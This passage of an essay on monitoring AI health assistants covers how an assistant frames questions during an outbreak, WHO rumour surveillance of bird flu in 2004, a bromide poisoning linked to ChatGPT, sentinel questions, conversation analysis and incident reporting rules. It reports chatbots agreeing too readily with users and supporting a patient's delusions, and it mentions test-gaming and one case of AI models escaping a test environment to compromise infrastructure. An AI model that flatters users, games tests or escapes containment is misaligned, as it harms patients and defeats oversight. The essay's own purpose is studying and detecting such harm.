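An official list of facilities may not show whether people can use them. The camps for displaced people described in *Facilitating hand hygiene in displacement camps during the COVID-19 pandemic*, including two in Congo, already had buckets with taps, but there were too few for everyone and many didn't work. An assistant that found a report of handwashing stations in a camp could easily conclude that the residents were able to wash their hands.

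Advice to go to hospital has the same weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health that some patients lacked insurance or transport, or could not easily leave work, and found no significant effect on how urgent it judged the case to be. This is right in one respect, since a stroke is just as urgent for someone without a car. But because ChatGPT Health was choosing between four levels of urgency, the result does not show whether it would have helped that person find a way to get to hospital.

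### What to ask before giving advice

Before giving advice during an outbreak, an assistant may need details of the user's location, symptoms, exposure and access to care. Providing each detail takes effort, and some details could harm the user if other people saw them.

| Question | How the answer could change the advice | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Where are you? | Determines which outbreak, vaccine and clinics are relevant | May identify someone in a small village; the district is often enough |
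| What are the symptoms, and how did they begin? | A sudden, severe headache needs emergency care | Several messages from someone who may be in pain |
| Have you been close to a sick person or touched a body? | A fever in Ituri may be Ebola | May reveal a relative's illness or an unofficial burial |
| Can you get clean water, transport and care today? | Advice has to fit what the person can do | May reveal poverty or displacement |

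An assistant should first check for danger signs and, if there are any, tell the user to get help before asking anything else. Someone who is struggling to breathe should not have to answer all four questions. After that check, the assistant should ask a question only if some possible answer would change its advice. For example, it can tell someone that salt water does not prevent Ebola without asking which district they live in.

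People also drop out of long interviews. If, hypothetically, 5% of the remaining users gave up at each question, about 81% (0.95⁴) would be left after four questions and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) after ten. People who pay for mobile data by the megabyte, or have little battery left, may give up sooner.

The privacy risk is greatest for questions about exposure. Where neighbours have threatened contact tracers, as in Bunia, a conversation that records both a village and contact with a body could expose a family if someone shares or seizes the phone. The assistant can reduce the risk by asking whether there was contact without asking for names, and by explaining why it needs to know. The company can let people ask without an account and delete the conversation afterwards.

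An assistant can avoid asking some questions by giving advice for more than one situation. It might recommend soap and water, or an alcohol hand rub for anyone without clean water. The user doesn't have to reveal anything, but must read a longer answer and choose the part that applies. This should work well for water, because people know whether they have any. It is riskier for a headache, because the user may not realise that it matters whether the pain started suddenly, so the assistant should ask about that directly.

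## From bird flu rumours in 2004 to monitoring AI assistants

Developers who test an AI assistant carefully will still miss some harmful answers, so they need a way to find them once the public is using it. Epidemiologists have a similar problem in rumour surveillance, where they look for a few real outbreaks among many unofficial reports. They want to find out whether anyone is ill, whereas a rumour tracker like the one in Liberia is used to collect people's beliefs and respond to them.

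### Forty rumours, nine of them true

In January 2004, 14 people in Vietnam were admitted to hospital with severe respiratory illness, and laboratories found the bird flu virus H5N1 in three of them. This strain normally infects only birds, and nobody knew how far it had spread. The WHO's regional office in Manila assigned one officer to find and follow up rumours of further outbreaks. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) describes the results.

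The officer read news websites, followed email discussions among health workers and regularly contacted WHO staff. A monitoring program widened the search by scanning more than 600 media sources and journals in several languages. For each rumour, the officer emailed or telephoned the WHO office in the country concerned, and that office asked the national health authorities to investigate.

Between 20 January and 26 February, the officer found 40 rumours about 12 countries and Hong Kong. The media supplied 19 and the WHO's own network 18. Embassy staff reported two, and one came from ProMED, an email service about outbreaks. The authorities confirmed nine of the 40, or 23%.

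| Rumour | Time to check | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chickens had died on a farm near Phnom Penh, Cambodia | 3 days | True | Thailand banned Cambodian poultry, Japan supplied antiviral drugs, and the WHO supplied protective equipment for people culling birds |
| Ducks were dying in Guangxi, southern China | 2 days | True | 48 countries banned Chinese poultry, and the WHO invited two Dutch experts to help |
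| A German tourist had returned from Asia with bird flu | 2 days | False | The WHO announced that the infection had not spread internationally |
| Four pigs in Vietnam had tested positive | Same day | False | The WHO and the UN's food agency publicised the result |
| A boy who died in Hong Kong might have caught bird flu in Guangdong | 13 days | False | Hong Kong reported the test results |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that turn out to be real, was 50% for rumours about animals (8 of 16) but about 4% for those about people (1 of 24). Even that one may not have been a case of bird flu. In one of the published examples, the authorities confirmed a report that people in Laos who had eaten chicken had died of natural causes. The WHO still released draft guidelines on food safety the next day.

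If the officer had followed up only the reports that seemed most likely to be true, most of those about people would have gone unchecked. A human outbreak could have been the start of a pandemic, and checking a rumour usually took only a few calls and a laboratory test. It therefore made sense to check rumours quickly, accept many false alarms and save the expensive measures for the few that were real. Denying a false rumour could also be useful. If the story about the pigs had gone uncorrected, health authorities might have started investigating everyone with symptoms who had been near a pig.

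True rumours took 2.7 days to verify on average and never more than five, while false ones took 9.3 days on average and one took 26. This is probably because a single positive sample can confirm an outbreak, while ruling one out may take several rounds of tests. A team that waits for every rumour to be settled will therefore spend most of its time on false ones.

The figures are less reliable because the governments that checked the rumours stood to lose trade if one was true. Samaan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do when the verifying authority "lacks credibility". That would have been useful in Haiti six years later. The researchers also could not count outbreaks that never produced a rumour, so nobody knows what share of real outbreaks the system found.

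The method remained in use. According to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region*, the Manila office began with Japanese funding for one trainee epidemiologist to scan the media each day. The international health rules of 2005 then authorised the WHO to ask governments to verify unofficial reports. In the studies reviewed by Salehinejad and colleagues, rumours still took an average of 3.8 to 10 days to reach the people responsible, and systems based in local health centres were faster than national ones.

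### How slowly the bromide case surfaced

Deployment monitoring means watching how an AI system behaves, and what its answers lead to, while the public is using it. As in 2004, the aim is to find signals, which are patterns or reports that suggest possible harm and need verification. But nobody has the job of telephoning hospitals about AI health answers, and a poisoning in 2024 shows how long a signal can take to appear without a system for finding it.

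*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not at first mention any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood tests showed far too much chloride, but his other results did not fit that reading. After talking to a poison control service, the doctors suspected bromide, which registers as chloride on common laboratory equipment.

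As the man improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide from the internet instead. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, over 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The case report came out on 5 August 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166* dates the man's hospital admission to 2024 but gives no month, so the report took between 7 and 19 months to appear. He had consulted ChatGPT at least three months before he was admitted. Anyone else who got a similar answer on the same day could have been eating bromide for ten months or more before doctors published a warning. OpenAI had also released newer models by then, so the product had changed since he used it.

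The doctors also never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It came with a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This result makes the man's account plausible, but the answer he got, that bromide could replace chloride, may have been about cleaning products.

Later accounts left out this uncertainty. Drummond writes in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* that the man "was told" the replacement was a good choice. Reports of AI harm can evidently change in the retelling, as other rumours do, which is a good reason to verify them. When Live Science asked about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not address what had happened. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, under which its products are not for diagnosing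 or treating any health condition.

### Sentinel questions

A sentinel question is a fixed test question that someone asks an assistant at regular intervals to detect errors or changes. It needs no user data, and a wrong answer can be visible the same day. Outsiders can do this without the company's permission, as the doctors did with their question about chloride.

The difficulty is that dangerous errors may be rare. If a share p of answers contains an error, the chance of finding at least one with n independent questions is:

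1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of answers are wrong, a team that asks 300 questions has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. It would probably find none and might wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe. With 3,000 questions, the chance is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a team needs roughly 3 ÷ p questions to be 95% sure of finding an error, where p is the proportion of answers that are wrong.

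The questions must also be independent. If a team translates 30 questions into ten languages, it cannot count them as 300 separate chances of finding a mistake, because a model that is wrong about a vaccine in French will often be wrong about it in Swahili. The team should still test several languages, since an assistant may give a good answer in English and a poor one in Lingala.

Sentinel questions work much better when the team already knows which answers matter. Suppose an assistant gives a misleading answer to "Is there an Ebola vaccine?" 30% of the time in Lingala. Asking that question ten times would give a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of seeing at least one misleading answer. During an outbreak, health workers could choose 50 such questions each week from hotline calls and rumour trackers. If they asked each one five times in each of three languages, they would have 750 answers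 to mark. Marking them at two minutes each would take 25 hours a week per assistant, so a small team could manage a few assistants but not dozens.

A team that watches for changes also has to allow for chance. If an assistant normally gets 2% of 300 questions wrong, the team should expect about six errors, but anything from two to eleven would be unremarkable. A rise from six errors one week to nine the next therefore doesn't show that the assistant has got worse. A single new error about a drug dose still deserves attention, whatever the total.

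Companies can also tune an assistant to pass a known test, so the team should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. The team should also test the ordinary app in the country concerned, because OpenAI objected that Full Fact's tests had used a developer interface.

The biggest gap in monitoring assistants with test questions is that someone has to think of the questions. Before the bromide case, few doctors would have thought to ask what could replace chloride. Single questions also miss harm that builds up over time. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks of conversation. The Oxford trial also showed that people can read a correct answer and still make a poor decision.

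### Analysing conversations without reading them

An AI company can look for errors nobody predicted, because it has the real conversations. *Clio*, a paper from Anthropic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to find patterns in them without anyone reading individual chats. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The program then converts each summary to a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a short description, and analysts see only those.

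In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At the same rate, analysing the 40 million health conversations ChatGPT received each day in January 2026 would cost about $20,000 a day. Another company's costs would differ, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring.

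Clio could probably have found a large enough group of users asking about salt substitutes. To protect privacy, it drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and its designers treat facts about a village of 100 people as private. It would therefore miss one man with an unusual diet or a rumour about one school in northern Liberia. The published analyses also exclude business customers, including companies that build their own apps on Claude, so they would not include conversations with a clinic's chatbot.

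Evidence that people ask about salt substitutes also doesn't show that the answers are dangerous. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, cannot show how common harms are. The tool's instructions favour finding every possible problem over avoiding false alarms. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem even in good ones, and it may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it doesn't hedge. The published accuracy figures cover topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to estimate how often something happens.

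Conversation analysis can still reveal faults that a sentinel question with no follow-up would not. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. With one conversation kept per user, about 6% were requests for personal guidance, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness. Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of the guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback.

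In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the tool in a pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only clusters and totals. None of the studies tested the accuracy of health answers. The work took about six months from the start of the partnerships to publication, which is far too slow for an epidemic, although much of that time went on agreements and reviews that a standing arrangement would not have to repeat. Because nobody could read the conversations, it was also hard to catch mistakes caused by badly worded questions.

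### Ten thousand flags for nine hundred harmful answers

A company could instead train a program to flag individual conversations with a dangerous health answer. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a million contain one. The program has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the harmful conversations, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones:

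true flags = 90% × 1,000 = 900

false flags = 1% × 999,000 = 9,990

positive predictive value = 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8.3%

About eleven of every twelve flags would be false, even though the program is quite accurate, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. Catching all 1,000 harmful conversations would raise the predictive value only to 9.1%, while increasing the specificity to 99.9% would raise it to 47%. A developer who wants fewer false alarms should therefore work on specificity.

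The WHO's system in 2004 had a predictive value of 23%, which is not much better, but its officer had only 40 rumours to check. Reviewing the 10,890 flags at five minutes each would take over 900 hours, or about five months of full-time work. With 40 million conversations a day and the same rates, the program would raise about 436,000 flags daily.

A second, more careful check can help. If it caught 90% of the true flags and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 810 true and 500 false flags would remain, for a predictive value of 62%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two versions of the same model would probably make related ones, since a model that has learned a false claim about a drug will not flag that claim in someone else's conversation.

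It may be better to check claims than whole conversations. Much as the Ivorian team did with rumours, a company could group flagged answers by the claim they make and ask doctors whether each claim is true, starting with the most dangerous. If 200 people had received the same bad advice about a salt substitute, doctors would have to assess it only once. Rare errors would still need individual attention, but doctors would have more time for them.

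### Asking users what happened

Even a perfect detector would not show whether anyone acted on an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts what people did afterwards, and proposes follow-up interviews. A company could ask users a week later whether they had followed the advice and how they were, and so learn about harms that people never reported to a doctor.

Most users would not reply if a company wrote to them. In the Zimbabwean WhatsApp experiment, 1% to 2% of subscribers answered the survey. If the company wrote to the users in the 900 correctly flagged conversations and 2% replied, it would have 18 answers. Surveying a random sample would be even less efficient. At a rate of one harmful conversation in a thousand, 2,000 replies would include only about two people who had received a harmful answer. People who are seriously ill or have lost trust in the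 assistant are presumably the least likely to respond.

Follow-up is therefore most useful when the company is unsure whether a flagged answer is dangerous, and when it includes a comparison group of people who asked similar questions and got good answers. If the company already knows an answer is dangerous, it should warn the user straight away instead of sending a questionnaire.

### Clinicians, poison centres and the public

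Doctors and poison centres see the harm itself, whatever question led to it. America's Poison Centers runs a national database that holds more than 83 million records and receives new data every 4.97 minutes. If a specialist had recorded "advice from an AI assistant" when the doctors called about the bromide patient, the signal could have been visible that day. But the patient did not at first mention taking anything, so staff would have to ask about AI routinely, and ask again once the patient was well enough to explain.

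The database could show a rise in poisonings even if nobody mentioned AI. Suppose poison centres normally hear of one sodium bromide case a month (an invented figure). They would see four or more in a month by chance only about 2% of the time, so four cases would justify a few phone calls. Three extra cases would not stand out for a common painkiller with thousands. The cause is also easier to identify when the harm follows quickly. Drummond describes a man in Japan who began vomiting within 30 minutes of eating wild mushrooms that AI had told him were edible, which left little doubt about what had made him ill.

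Clinicians learn more when they can see the conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts from a patient's chats, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A substance induced the patient's mania, so we cannot tell from the excerpts how much the chatbot added to it. But other doctors can judge the replies for themselves, which was impossible in the bromide case.

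Many other reports come from journalists. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found numerous prominent stories, which covered at least three suicides or suicide attempts that relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had contributed to. According to the review, these accounts lack clinical validation. They should be treated like the newspaper rumours in 2004, when the officer followed up each one without assuming it was true.

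Incident reports also over-represent bad outcomes. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes an AI platform that told a patient to call the poison helpline. Good advice like this seldom attracts attention, so incident reports cannot show whether assistants do more harm than good.

Members of the public can report problems too, but the channels are scattered. A Claude user can press a feedback button that sends the conversation to Anthropic. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which lists five published accounts of the bromide case and uses the publication date as the date of the incident. But someone who still believes a false answer has no reason to report it. A better channel would accept the conversation, along with the date, the language, the assistant's name and what happened next, and would forward serious cases to a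 clinician the same day.

| Method | How soon it could reveal harm | Who runs it now |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel questions | The same day, if someone has thought of the question | Researchers and fact-checkers, mostly in occasional tests |
| Conversation analysis | Within days inside a company; about six months in Anthropic's pilot | AI companies |
| Follow-up with users | Days or weeks after the answer | Apparently nobody as a routine; Anthropic has proposed it |
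| Poison centre records | Minutes after a call, if staff record the AI advice | Poison centres, for other purposes |
| Clinical case reports | 7 to 19 months after admission in the bromide case | Doctors who choose to write them |
| Public reports | The same day, if the user notices the error | AI companies and the AI Incident Database |

### The missing denominator

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports. They use the proportional reporting ratio to see whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug:

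PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the harm, and b is the number of all its other reports. The letters c and d are the same counts for all other drugs combined. If a drug has 200 reports and 20 concern liver damage, its share is 10%. If all other drugs together have 50,000 reports and 1,000 concern liver damage, their share is 2%, so the ratio is 5. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and a statistical test excludes chance.

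The ratio does not measure risk, since it may be high because a newspaper has warned about liver damage or because patients report few other problems with the drug. But regulators can then use prescription and sales figures to estimate how many people took the drug, and work out how often the harm occurs.

Both steps are difficult with AI assistants. There is no large common pool of reports with standard names for each harm, so b, c and d are mostly unknown. If one company had an easy reporting button for health problems and another accepted only complaints about billing, the first company's assistant would look more dangerous. A company may also change its model while keeping the product's name, as if a manufacturer changed a pill without changing the label.

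The number of people exposed is even harder to find. Three poisonings would be an emergency if 3,000 people had asked about salt substitutes, but if three million had asked, the rate would be one in a million, though the answer would still need correcting. Only the company could count those people. Public totals are too broad and change quickly. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial from March, cited OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people a week asking about health and wellness. By July, the figure was over 300 million. Reports could have risen by 30% in those months without any change in the quality of the answers.

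Companies could help by publishing how many conversations their assistants have each month on each of perhaps 100 health topics, by language and model version. They would not have to reveal any individual conversation. Researchers would also need to agree on whether to count answers, conversations or people, since one worried person may ask the same question twenty times.

### Duties to report

In the European Union, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product laws, including those on medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone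 has died. A general assistant would not usually count as high-risk just because people ask it about their health.

Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to someone's health. The reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI. Under the amendments, the AI Office will also become the only supervisor of systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It will receive serious incident reports from the providers of those systems.

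How this will work in practice is unsettled. The European Commission was still preparing guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems when it proposed the amendments. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, discuss a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

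The United States seems to have no general federal duty to report harm from an assistant's health answers. Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days. But whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a model, so it would not require a developer to report that a man was poisoned by bromide.

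None of these duties would have helped much in the bromide case even if they had applied, because a company can report only what it knows. The man's doctors had no duty to tell OpenAI, and OpenAI had no obvious way to learn that one of its users was in hospital. A 15-day reporting deadline helps only if someone has a quick way to tell the company.

### The privacy objection

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses and pregnancies, and about relatives they are hiding from the authorities. These users have not agreed to take part in disease surveillance, and some would stop asking health questions if they thought someone was monitoring their conversations. Some American states give consumer health data special protection, and Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* makes separate disclosures to residents of Washington State and states with similar laws.

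Removing names and publishing only summaries may not be enough to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could recover the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic had asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from its pilot data, and they could not identify anyone in two weeks. Anthropic considers an attack through planted conversations extremely difficult in practice. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker, and that only formal mathematical guarantees would be sufficient.

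The objection is strong enough to rule out letting a health ministry search everyone's conversations, but monitoring often doesn't require access to them. If a summary shows that many people are asking about salt substitutes, staff can ask the assistant themselves, as the doctors did with ChatGPT 3.5. If they get the dangerous answer, they have verified the error without opening anyone's chat. This works less well for errors that depend on a long conversation, but for those the company can use conversations that users have chosen to share, or ask a patient's permission through a doctor.

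The company should also give outsiders less detailed summaries than it gives its own safety staff, and raise the minimum size of each group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the pilot. These changes make small communities even harder to see, so their problems will have to be found through sentinel questions and local health workers.

### When to verify, correct and withdraw

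A monitoring team should decide in advance how much evidence it needs before acting, or it will argue about each case while people continue to get the answer. There appears to be no accepted standard for AI health answers. The following thresholds would be a reasonable starting point:

| Step | What should trigger it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | One report of serious harm, one dangerous answer to a sentinel question, or three separate reports of a lesser error | Begin the same day |
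| Add a temporary warning | Serious harm is plausible and verification will take longer than a day | 24 hours |
| Correct | Staff reproduce the error, or a clinician confirms it in a conversation that a user has shared | Two days if it could injure someone, otherwise two weeks |
| Withdraw | The answer could kill or permanently injure someone and is probably wrong, or a correction has failed | A few hours |

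A single report of serious harm has to be enough to start verification. A team following the three-case rule used in drug safety would have ignored the bromide patient. Most reports will probably be false or impossible to confirm, as in 2004, and the team should not treat that as failure. But if fewer than about one in 50 reports leads to a correction, the team could ask for more detail before involving a doctor.

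"Probably wrong" is too strict a test for withdrawing some answers and too loose for others. If W is the harm from leaving a wrong answer in place and C is the harm from removing a correct one, the company should withdraw the answer when the probability that it is wrong exceeds:

C ÷ (C + W)

Hardly anyone would suffer if an assistant stopped suggesting substitutes for table salt. If a wrong suggestion is 99 times as harmful as a missing one, the threshold for withdrawing it is a 1% chance that it is wrong, and a single plausible report is enough. For a recipe for rehydration fluid during a cholera epidemic, a missing answer might be as deadly as a wrong one, which raises the threshold to 50%. The company can reduce the harm of withdrawing an answer, and so act on weaker evidence, by replacing it with a short text that doctors have checked and the number of a local helpline.

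Clinicians outside the company should decide whether a serious error is real, because the company, like the UN in Haiti, has an interest in the result.

One correct answer after a correction is weak evidence that the error is gone, because answers can vary, as ChatGPT's did about bixonimania. If the error still appeared in 1% of answers, the team would need to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The team should ask in each language and with different wording, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

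The company should also warn people who have already received a dangerous answer, because they may still be following it. It can send the warning to everyone who asked about the subject, since someone who got a good answer loses little by reading that sodium bromide is not safe to eat. The notification on the phone's screen should say only that an earlier answer has an important update, in case someone else sees it.
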